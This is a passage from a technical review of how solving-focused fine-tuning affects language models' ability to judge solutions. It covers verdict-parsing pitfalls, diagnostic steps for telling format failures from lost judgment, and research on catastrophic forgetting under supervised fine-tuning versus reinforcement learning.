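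The researchers say only that the judging score uses the ground-truth answer, and they count any output without a readable verdict as a rejection. If the score is plain accuracy, the "solving" column is also the score a program would get by accepting every answer. In mathematics, the parent's outcome judging beat that program by 17 points, and the specialist's beat it by less than 4. In science, the margin stayed between 5 and 6 points. In that case, the outcome scores rose largely with the share of correct answers, and some of the +0.63 correlation is built into the measure.

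There is some reason to doubt that the score is plain accuracy. The agent specialist scored 99.4 on process judging for code, although only about 63% of its programs were correct. If the score were plain accuracy, a 4-billion-parameter model would have to predict from its reasoning, almost without error, whether a program it couldn't see would pass its tests. That would be a remarkable ability, but the paper doesn't mention it. The score may instead cover only correct solutions, in which case it is a true positive rate and doesn't measure how many wrong solutions a model accepts. The comparisons with always accepting hold only if the score is plain accuracy.

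### Why the instruction-following result is hard to interpret

A mathematics solution's reasoning usually contains its answer, so a process judge can see nearly everything that matters. In an instruction-following task, such as writing a summary in exactly three bullet points, the reasoning may contain only a plan to write three bullet points. The process judge doesn't see the response containing the summary, so it has to predict whether the model carried out its plan.

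*To Mix or To Merge* recognizes this problem and attributes the low process scores to false acceptances, in which the judge approves a good plan and misses the failure in the output. For the instruction-following specialist, that can explain at most a small part of the loss. The specialist obeyed every instruction in about 91% of its responses. If the score is plain accuracy, accepting every failure would lower it only to about 91. The specialist scored 61.6, so it must have rejected at least 30% of its correct responses or given no readable verdict on them. If the score is a true positive rate, false acceptances don't affect it.

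The prompt may be responsible. It describes the model as a "strict judge" and asks for a verdict of "insufficient" whenever correctness can't be determined. For a response that the judge can't see, "insufficient" is arguably the verdict the prompt calls for. A model just trained for 400 steps to follow instructions exactly might give it more often. This is a guess, because the study used one prompt for each kind of judging and doesn't report how often each model rejected solutions. If it is right, training changed how the specialist interprets the request but didn't harm its ability to judge the work.

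### Larger falls outside the specialist's domain

Some of the specialists lost more when they judged work from a field they hadn't trained on. The coding specialist fell from 91.8 to 82.9 when judging the reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems. The science specialist lost nearly 6 points in mathematics on both kinds of judging. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few of them could account for much of either change.

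The mathematics specialist solved 58.5% of the science questions, up from its parent's 42.7% and above the science specialist's 53.8%, but its process-judging score fell from 73.4 to 56.2. If that score is plain accuracy, the parent was 16 points more accurate at judging its science reasoning than a program that always gives the more common verdict, while the specialist was 2 points less accurate than that program. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be noise alone.

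This is the study's clearest case of a model getting better at solving problems but worse at checking reasoning, and it happened outside the specialist's field of training. Yet the same specialist's score on science for *outcome* judging, where it sees only the bare answer, rose from 48.3 to 60.9. A model can judge a bare answer partly by solving the problem or recalling the answer, even when the prompt forbids solving, so better solving may have helped it judge answers but not reasoning.

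By contrast, the agent specialist's process scores rose on all four tests, to an average of 91.1 from the parent's 83.3, although none of the tests involved using tools. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to the training, in which the model had to read the result of each action before choosing the next one. That sounds plausible, because reading results is a form of checking that affects the reward. But the study has only one agent specialist, trained once. The specialist's solving scores also stayed close to the parent's on three of the four tests, so it may have kept its ability to judge process partly because training changed its behavior less on those tests.

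### Joint training, merging and distillation

Developers who want a single model that covers every domain can train on all the domains together or train specialists and combine them. *To Mix or To Merge* compares the two approaches, and the resulting models differ much more in process judging than the single-domain specialists do.

For joint training, the researchers trained the same parent for 1,000 steps on a mixture of problems from the five domains. For weight merging, they combined the parameter differences between the parent and each of the five specialists, without further training. They also tried distillation, training the parent to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each token in the parent's own answers.

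| Model | Average solving | Average outcome judging | Average process judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 58.5 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Joint training | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Weight merging | 73.0 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Distillation | 73.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

The solving averages come from the four tests used for judging, and the weight-merging row assumes that the researchers judged with the merging method that scored best overall. All three combined models solve about equally well, but the jointly trained model lost 25 points in process judging, while the merged and distilled models lost only 1 or 2. Better solving can't by itself explain that loss, since the other two models improved about as much without it. This is evidence against the paper's general claim that process judging degrades as solving improves, and a reason to look at how the models were trained.

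Joint training lowered process-judging scores mostly on two tests, from 72.3 to 27.5 on instruction following and from 73.4 to 42.6 on science. Scores fell less on code, from 95.7 to 76.1, and least on mathematics, from 91.8 to 86.2.

Leniency can't be the main reason for the score of 27.5. The jointly trained model followed all the instructions in 93.5% of its responses, so if the score is plain accuracy, accepting every failure would lower it by at most 6.5 points. The other 66 points of error must then come from correct responses that the model rejected or left without a readable verdict, which is at least 70% of its correct responses. *To Mix or To Merge* explains the score by saying that a sound plan misleads the judge, but that would make the judge accept failed responses rather than reject correct ones.

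The researchers suggest that joint training made the model attend to superficial patterns in the text, and they interpret the collapse as a sign of interference between domains. They don't test either idea. The jointly trained model also trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for each specialist, and they don't report its judging scores at an earlier step, so the length of training could matter as much as the mixture of domains. Unreadable verdicts could also explain the collapse, though the model scored 80.5 on outcome judging of the same instruction-following task with a very similar output format, so it could clearly produce readable verdicts some of the time.

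Joint training used about 10,000 hours of GPU time, compared with about 17,000 for the five specialists and the distillation. *To Mix or To Merge* recommends joint training where computing power is limited, and training separate specialists and merging them where self-verification matters. The advice to merge is based on one run of each method with one small model, but it is easy to test, because a developer who already has the specialists can merge them in minutes and run both models on the same labelled solutions.

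### General post-training and other families' solutions

Lu and colleagues compared published models instead of training their own. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, from school mathematics and Sudoku to social science. Their evidence on training comes from 12 base models in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and the post-trained versions that Alibaba made from them. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3.

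Post-training seems to have made the models worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families. When they judged their own solutions, the false positive rate rose and verifier gain fell in both families. They also rejected fewer of their correct solutions, so they had become more willing to accept their own work in general. When they judged solutions from other families, verifier gain rose, most of all for Qwen3.

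A comparison of the study's 21 post-trained models gives a similar result. The more accurate solvers accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Larger models rejected fewer correct solutions, but size had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they accepted.

Lu and colleagues suspected that models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. They used a standard text-embedding model to convert 12 models' solutions into vectors, then measured the average similarity between each pair of models' solutions across the problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Higher similarity also went with clearly lower verifier gain when the solver and verifier came from different families, but gains within families were too small to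 show a strong relationship.

Another version of the analysis measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for some solvers writing more predictable text than others. False acceptances again rose with similarity, both within and between families. Between families, verifier gain fell as similarity increased, but within families it rose very slightly.

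Resemblance may not be the cause, though. Two models that write alike were often trained on similar data, so they may be prone to the same errors, and a verifier prone to the solver's error would accept it however the solution was worded. Strong models may also resemble each other because they are strong, and strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch. One could isolate the effect of resemblance by rewording a wrong solution in the verifier's style, keeping the mistake, and checking whether the verifier accepts it more often.

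Lu and colleagues tested whether the newest models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This fits the pattern between families, but the phrase count is a crude measure. A solution can contain "wait" without checking anything, and the count doesn't show whether a check found a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that most such checks have little effect on the final answer. If that holds for Qwen3, the model would have had more mistakes left to catch than the 96% suggests.

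A simpler objection is that verifier gain can't exceed the share of solutions that were wrong. If the 35.4% improvement for Qwen3 is in percentage points, as seems likely, post-training lowered the ceiling on its self-verification gain by about 35 points. Self-verification gain could therefore fall a lot without the model getting any worse at judging solutions. The ceiling for solutions from other families stays the same, because the verifier's training doesn't change those solutions, and this difference partly explains the contrast between the two settings.

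The rise in false acceptances doesn't have this problem, since that rate counts only wrong solutions. But a stronger solver's wrong solutions are harder to catch. The better results on other families' work suggest the models hadn't lost their general ability to recognize errors.

Even the comparison on other families' work uses somewhat different solvers before and after post-training. Lu and colleagues treat a base family and its post-trained version as two families, so the "other" work judged by Qwen3's base models included solutions by the strong post-trained Qwen3 models, while the post-trained models judged solutions by the weaker base models. These Qwen3 models make up roughly a sixth of the solvers in each case. The post-trained verifiers had easier mistakes to catch and more room for gain, which would account for some of the improvement.

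Discarding outputs without a boxed verdict could also affect the comparison. Base models are less used to such instructions, so their scores may reflect only the cases in which they understood the request. Alibaba's post-training taught the models to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training only on solutions in one field.

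Lu and colleagues' study is nonetheless the only one of these that includes large models. The controlled experiments with solving-only training use models of at most 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues say they went no larger because of the cost of computing. Similar tests on the larger models of 2026 appear scarce. Small models often start with so little checking ability that training can't erode much of it. A developer who trains a much larger specialist would therefore learn more from saving the parent model and testing both than from extrapolating these results.

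## Telling an unusable verdict from a wrong one

Some of the drops in score in these training experiments may come from outputs in which a program could not find a verdict. An evaluator who mistakes such outputs for bad judgment might retrain or reject a model that only needs a different prompt.

### How a check can fail without a misjudgment

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to check solutions from ProcessBench, and many of the outputs contained no readable verdict. Sometimes a model tried to solve the problem from scratch and then answered in the wrong format. The researchers think this behavior probably comes from the model's training. Other outputs ran until the token limit or got stuck repeating the same text.

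In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B checks a solution for the value of the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/…))). It finds a faulty multiplication in step 6 and concludes that the solution is flawed from there on. It then only had to put "no" in a box, but it works out the value itself instead. It correctly gets √2 by algebra, then gets about 2.414 from a bad numerical estimate, and repeatedly tries to reconcile the two. A program that searches for a boxed verdict finds none, although the model had already rejected the solution.

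This model's accurate checks mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens. The inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000, which suggests many of them hit the token limit.

The evaluator's own settings can cause the same failure. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary between runs, about 24% of one judge's outputs had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of the other's. The researchers had limited that judge to 128 tokens of reasoning, and they expected a normal limit to fix the problem.

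### One set of outputs, three accuracies

Suppose a parent model and its specialist each judge the same 100 solutions, 50 right and 50 wrong. The parent always gives a readable verdict, and 80 of its verdicts are correct. The specialist gives 70 readable verdicts:

| Specialist's output | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 36 | 6 |
| Rejects | 4 | 24 |
| No readable verdict | 10 | 20 |

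Of the 70 readable verdicts, 60 are correct. Whether the specialist looks better or worse than its parent depends on how the evaluator treats the 30 unreadable ones.

| Treatment of the 30 unreadable outputs | Specialist's accuracy | Compared with the parent's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 60 of 100, or 60% | 20 points worse |
| Discard them | 60 of 70, or 86% | 6 points better |
| Count them as rejections | 80 of 100, or 80% | the same |

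Counting missing verdicts as errors makes sense for someone who wants to use the model exactly as it is. Counting them as rejections suits a system that keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one, since it would try again after a missing verdict. None of the three figures measures how well the specialist judged the 30 solutions.

Discarding unusable verdicts also means that each judge's score covers a different set of items, a problem *JudgeSense* (2026) points out for judges that refuse some items. Suppose the parent was correct on 62 of the 70 solutions that the specialist judged, and on 18 of the other 30. The specialist, with 60 correct out of 70, appears to lead by 86% to 80%, but only because it skipped harder solutions. On the shared 70, the parent leads by 62 to 60.

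If the specialist had given all 100 verdicts, anywhere from none to all of the 30 missing ones could have been correct, so its accuracy would have been between 60% and 90%. The parent's 80% is inside that range, so we can't tell from this test whether the specialist's judgment changed.

Published results can depend on this choice too. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models predict which of two responses people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. Depending on the model, 62.7% to 100% of verdicts were readable, and the paper counted the rest as errors. By that rule, GPT-4o-mini scored 46.6% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 46.2%. But only 87.6% of the Qwen model's verdicts were readable, and dividing its accuracy by that share gives about 53%, against 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The same correction raises Phi-4-mini, the weakest judge, only from 26% to 41%. Always answering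 "tie" would have scored 48%, so formatting alone doesn't explain Phi-4-mini's low accuracy.

When few verdicts are unreadable, the range of possible accuracy can be narrow enough to show whether they explain a gap between two models. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer was correct. Phi-4-mini-Instruct gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time, and Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, a reasoning model of the same size and family, 83.3%. Only 1.7% of the reasoning model's verdicts were unreadable. Even if all of those had been correct, its accuracy would have been 85%, so unreadable output can't explain the whole gap.

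Two larger reasoning models in the family did slightly better than the ordinary Phi-4, so the result doesn't suggest that reasoning training generally harms judging. The judges also saw the reference answer, so the task was largely to compare two answers.

### Six diagnostic steps

An evaluator can narrow down the cause in six steps, five of which leave the model's weights alone.

A study should first report the valid-verdict rate, with separate counts of verdicts lost to refusals, wrong formatting and running out of tokens. If the rate is close to 100% for both parent and specialist, format does not explain a gap between their scores. The rate applies only to the prompt and language tested. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that a large Qwen3 model gave usable output in most settings but often failed when asked to reason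 step by step in Greek. Some judges in that study also returned valid but empty JSON (a structured text format), which a syntax check alone would have missed. A high rate is not evidence of good judgment, since a program that always prints "correct" has a rate of 100%.

The next step is to re-read the failed outputs with a more lenient parser. If this recovers many verdicts and they are mostly right, the model was judging well but writing its verdicts in the wrong place. Lenient parsers can also make mistakes, however. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes one that searched for "CORRECT" first, so it found a match inside every "INCORRECT". The first run reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. The researchers noticed the error only because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves.

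A language model used as the parser may report its own verdict when the text doesn't contain one. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), three models read other models' analyses of whether code was vulnerable. When an analysis ended in a verdict line, the readers nearly always reported that verdict. About 5,200 analyses had no such line, but the readers still reported a verdict for more than 99% of them. The results depended on the reader, so some of those verdicts may have been the reader's own. Hiding the original problem from the reader and checking a sample by hand both help. If a model is asked to check an answer of 28 and gives a boxed answer of 152 instead of a verdict, that shouldn't count as a rejection unless the aim is to measure solving.

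The third step is to constrain the output by letting the model reason freely, then permitting only tokens that form a valid verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends this as standard practice for tests of judges. If accuracy returns to the parent model's level, the format was probably the main problem. However, constraining the output makes the valid-verdict rate 100% whatever the model does, and a model cut off in the middle of a loop has to give a verdict that may mean nothing.

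A test should also let the model reason before giving its verdict, because a low score under a tight token limit may only mean that the model needs to reason first. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts given within 10 tokens with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The short limit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 86.6% to 77.5%, although nearly all its verdicts were readable either way. Phi-4's accuracy rose slightly under the short limit, from 87.2% to 89.6%.

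Fourth, compare the probabilities of the two verdicts directly. Khalifa and colleagues let their trained verifiers finish reasoning, append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compute

score = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Dividing the probability of one verdict word by the sum of both gives a score even when the model would have written something else. If parent and specialist have the same area under the ROC curve but the specialist's written verdicts are worse, the fault is in the specialist's threshold or its output. The score can mislead because it hides how unlikely both words were. Probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 give a score of 0.75, even though the model would almost always have written a number. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that these scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are poor measures of confidence.

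A fifth option is to train a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations while its weights stay frozen. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used probes to predict whether reasoning models' own answers were correct. Simple probes, many of them linear, worked well, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model reached an area under the curve above 0.9 on AIME problems. If a probe works as well on the specialist as on its parent, the information needed for judging is probably still there, whether or not the specialist uses it. But a probe, like a verifier, can score well by estimating a problem's difficulty, so it needs to be tested on the same balanced pool, using problems it wasn't trained on. A probe that fails is weak evidence of a loss, since the information may be in a form that a small classifier can't extract.

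The last step is to fine-tune a copy of the specialist on a few hundred verdicts and test it at several points, say after 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. A quick return to the parent's level suggests that the specialist never lost the ability. This is the most persuasive of the six results but also the easiest to misread, because fine-tuning can also teach a model to check work it couldn't check before.

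### Reasoning training and obedience

Four studies help explain why a specialist might stop giving usable verdicts. They measure whether models follow instructions or keep to an output structure in general, but none of them tests models on judging a solution. *PRIMEAPE*, *SLMJury* and Khalifa and colleagues' experiments measure verdicts directly.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), is the best controlled of the four. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. They used several methods to train four base models to solve mathematics problems. These were fine-tuning on about 18,000 correct chains of thought from QwQ-32B, the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. One version of reinforcement learning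 alone added a small reward for marking off the reasoning with special tokens. The table gives the percentage of responses that obeyed every instruction.

| Base model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
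| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent decline in instruction-following. With 420 problems, a score of 10% has a 95% interval of about 3 points on either side, so most of the individual changes could be noise. The general 7B model's drop is too large to be noise. Fine-tuning halved its score. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, and the format reward prevented most of that drop but made the model somewhat worse at solving problems. The mathematics models already followed instructions poorly, so their scores had little room to fall.

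Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did poorly at finding errors on ProcessBench, and its approval of flawed work was probably mostly a real failure to find or report mistakes rather than a formatting problem. The model does have trouble following instructions, and obeyed all of them in only 9% of its responses when Fu and colleagues tested it among 23 finished reasoning models. But Zheng and colleagues found that it passed 94% of the correct solutions on ProcessBench, which required a readable verdict, so it could use the format when it saw no error.

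Fu and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59% of its responses, up from 44%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%. Repeating the request for a verdict just before a verifier answers is an easy step to try before retraining it.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models, mostly changing the prompt rather than the training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval, and for all of them on ComplexBench, which combines several interdependent instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval with the same weights. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. They found differences of under 2 points and note that these comparisons aren't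 fully controlled.

A request to reason can therefore cause formatting errors that look like damage from training. The effect depends on the instruction, since reasoning made the models more likely to break simple rules such as word limits but helped them produce valid JSON. An evaluator should test both the parent model and the specialist with and without a request to reason.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning. On 300 questions, six open models followed such instructions 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the main response. "Judge the solution, don't solve the problem yourself" is also an instruction about reasoning, so a model checking work may well ignore it and still put a proper verdict in the final response, which is the better place to ask for one.

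Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. A few hundred examples don't always fix a format problem, so slow progress in the sixth diagnostic step doesn't prove that the model has lost its ability to judge.

### Losing the reasoning but keeping the answers

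In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) provide a way to separate lost structure from lost ability. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on about 2,700 chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate reasoning trace. They then classified each output's reasoning trace as valid, empty, missing or cut short, and reported accuracy both overall and for outputs with a valid trace.

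Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any valid traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions kept rising. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B ended with valid traces in 60% of outputs and an overall accuracy of 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it produced a valid trace, which implies that it was right only about half the time when it didn't. Much of the decline may therefore come from reasoning less often, though the questions on which it still reasoned could also have been easier.

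The same analysis works for verdicts. An evaluation should report the valid-verdict rate, overall accuracy, and accuracy among valid verdicts together. If the first two fall but accuracy among valid verdicts holds, the first thing to suspect is an output problem. The items with valid verdicts may be easier than the rest, so the evaluation should also report the parent model's accuracy on those same items.

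These results also complicate the sixth diagnostic step. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on bare verdicts might train it to stop reasoning, so the test itself could make its checking worse. Twist and colleagues reduced the damage by inserting an empty reasoning section into each training example and leaving it out of the loss, so that training didn't reward the model for skipping its reasoning. On chemistry, a distilled Llama model then kept valid reasoning traces in 62% of its outputs, compared with none under its default format. The method worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, whose traces were often unfinished.

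### A thousand worked checks

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their four reasoning models to check solutions, and called the result ThinkPRM. For training data, they used PRM800K problems and had QwQ-32B-Preview write verification chains that judge each step of a solution. They kept 1,000 chains that had a readable verdict on every step, agreed with the human labels and stayed within 4,096 tokens. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems before and after training, and the share of unusable outputs.

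| Model | F1 | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

The smallest model gained more than 70 points with training, and its unusable outputs almost disappeared. Learning to finish its checks and put the verdict in the box doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because most of its readable verdicts before training must have been poor too. If the half that were readable had all been correct, its F1 would have been about 65, assuming unreadable outputs count as errors and are spread evenly. It scored 5, far below the paper's random baseline of 39.

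Another rough calculation gives the share of the gain that came from format. If half of the trained 1.5B model's outputs were made unusable again, at random, its F1 would drop from 76 to about 50, so repairing unusable outputs accounts for roughly 26 of the 71 points it gained. By the same calculation, format accounts for about a third of the 14B model's gain and a quarter of the 7B model's. QwQ gained 22 points even though its unusable outputs nearly doubled, so its improvement came entirely from better verdicts.

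These scores aren't comparable with Zheng and colleagues' F1 scores. Khalifa and colleagues asked only for one verdict on the whole solution, and they apparently used the ordinary definition of F1, since random guessing would score 50, not 39, under Zheng's definition.

A change in prompt wording also improved one measure while worsening the other. When Khalifa and colleagues asked QwQ to find the first incorrect step before giving its yes-or-no verdict, its F1 on the same problems rose from 50.6 to 65.4 without any training. But its share of unusable outputs also rose, from 7.9% to 18.3%, so choosing the prompt with more valid verdicts would have meant choosing the one with the lower F1.

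### When fast recovery means the ability was there

ThinkPRM's thousand examples had chains averaging about 1,000 tokens each, so the models saw roughly a million tokens of detailed checking, which is enough to teach something new. For the three R1 models, that checking came from QwQ, which is larger than any of them. The 1.5B model's 71-point jump is the most striking result but also the weakest evidence of an existing ability, because the model could have learned to check from QwQ's examples.

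QwQ is the more convincing case because it trained on its own chains. Human labels determined which chains to keep, but no stronger model supplied the reasoning. The better prompt had already produced about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning, so the model had much of the ability beforehand.

Even QwQ's recovery doesn't show that its earlier training had *suppressed* the ability. That would require evidence that its parent model could check well under the same conditions, and Khalifa and colleagues didn't test the parent models. The same doubt is stronger for the mathematics specialist that reached an F1 of 56.5 after training on step labels, because PRM800K contains hundreds of thousands of them.

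An evaluator with access to the parent model can do better by training both models on the same small set of verdicts. Suppression is the likely explanation if the parent already checks well and gains little, while the specialist catches up within a few dozen examples. If both check poorly at first and improve together, they are probably learning to check from the examples.

Another useful test is to train a copy of the specialist to give verdicts in the same format on an easy, unrelated task, such as checking spelling. These examples teach it nothing about its domain, so if its checking of mathematics or diagnoses recovers, the obstacle was the form of the request. If it recovers only on the kinds of mistake in the training examples, it probably learned something new.

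If an ability was suppressed, the curve should also rise quickly and then level off near the parent's score. When Khalifa and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 chains to 65,000, the verifiers improved further at selecting correct mathematics solutions but became somewhat worse in other domains. The continued improvement in mathematics looks more like learning a new skill than recovering a suppressed one.

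Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because bare verdicts may suppress reasoning and a few hundred examples may not fix the format. Lost ability is the most likely explanation if the parent model can separate right solutions from wrong ones but the specialist can't do so in its written verdicts, its probabilities or a probe, even after fine-tuning that preserved its reasoning.

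## Catastrophic forgetting and the choice of training method

If a specialized model has become worse at checking solutions, its developer needs to know how training it to solve problems could have caused the loss and whether another training method would have done less damage. Research on catastrophic forgetting addresses both questions, but most of it measures general knowledge, coding or instruction-following, not the ability to judge solutions.

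### How learning to solve can change a verdict

Supervised fine-tuning on a solution y to a problem x lowers the loss

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token y_t after the problem and the earlier tokens. The loss falls when the weights change so that the solution's tokens become more probable. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, including one that shows a finished solution and asks for a verdict.

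How much a change spreads depends partly on how similar two prompts look inside the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work this out for a small network that stores facts. When the network learns new facts, its internal state for an old fact changes at a rate of roughly

−α × (average error signal on the new facts)

where α measures how much structure all the prompts share. At α = 0, this common push disappears. A request to check the cosine solution repeats the cosine problem word for word, so it probably overlaps a lot with a request to solve it.

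Solution-only training data contains no verdicts, so nothing in it counteracts such a push. If the word "incorrect" becomes less probable after a flawed solution, the loss stays the same. The model's behavior on verdict prompts can therefore change in any way that happens to help with solving.

Training can also change which task the model takes a prompt to be. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that models infer the task from the prompt and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the trained tasks. A similar idea appears as a formula in Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*:

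P(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(output | prompt, task)

Suppose that a model asked for a verdict on a solution checks it 90% of the time and solves the problem itself the other 10%. If 80% of its verdicts are right when it checks, 72% of its outputs contain a right verdict. If training on solutions then makes it check only 30% of the time, that share falls to 24%, even though its verdicts are still right 80% of the time when it checks. Training could instead make the verdicts themselves less accurate, which would be a loss of judgment.

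### Abilities that come back and abilities that don't

There is good evidence that models often keep abilities they have stopped using. Kotha and colleagues changed only the prompts and recovered reasoning that had seemed lost after fine-tuning on code. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models trained on repeated solutions regained mathematical ability after further training on format alone.

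Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a more controlled test with invented biographies. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

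They then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Even a copy taken at the end of the second round of training answered 96% of the held-out questions correctly after retraining. The retraining data didn't contain those answers, so the model must still have had them stored.

A quick recovery of the ability to check work would be less conclusive, because retraining a model on some verdicts can teach it a skill that applies to other verdicts, whereas retraining it on some people's birthdays can't teach it other people's birthdays.

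Longer training can do lasting damage. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they generated, but when those rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still use them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the time the internal representations of the missing rules began to change.

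Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, doubled the time before the models stopped writing with the missing rules but quadrupled the time before their internal representations deteriorated. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If checking behaves like reading in these experiments, a specialized model could stop giving good verdicts well before it loses the knowledge behind them, and a lower learning rate would leave more time to intervene.

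Palit and colleagues found temporary and lasting losses in the same training run. Recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old facts' representations in the same direction, and subtracting that shift removed the collapse. The slow decline came from changes that were specific to each fact and kept accumulating.

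*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests how supervised fine-tuning could change a model's verdicts even if every training example is correct. It analyzes a simple classifier that outputs one token, much like a verifier that answers only "correct" or "incorrect". Supervised fine-tuning also fits the style of its examples, which can move the boundary between the classes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem under idealized conditions. A real verifier writes many tokens and has far more complicated internals, so this is a possible but undemonstrated cause of a shifted acceptance threshold.

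### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, called on-policy data, whereas SFT usually relies on text from a person or another model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use under dozens of settings. They then tested existing abilities, including general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. These stayed nearly unchanged under reinforcement learning as the model improved at the new task, but declined under SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

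Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move from those of its parent on the *new* task. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) × log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the parent, π is the trained model, and the sum covers every possible output y. The result is averaged over prompts x from the new task. The average is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it is large when the trained model gives very low probability to outputs the parent usually produces.

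Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one algebraic and one geometric, and the parent model writes the algebraic one 80% of the time and the geometric one otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so the trained model might still write the algebraic one 70% of the time. SFT on a textbook that mostly uses geometry might reduce that to 10%.

| | Algebraic | Geometric | KL divergence from the parent |
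|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.8 log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03 |
| After SFT | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36 |

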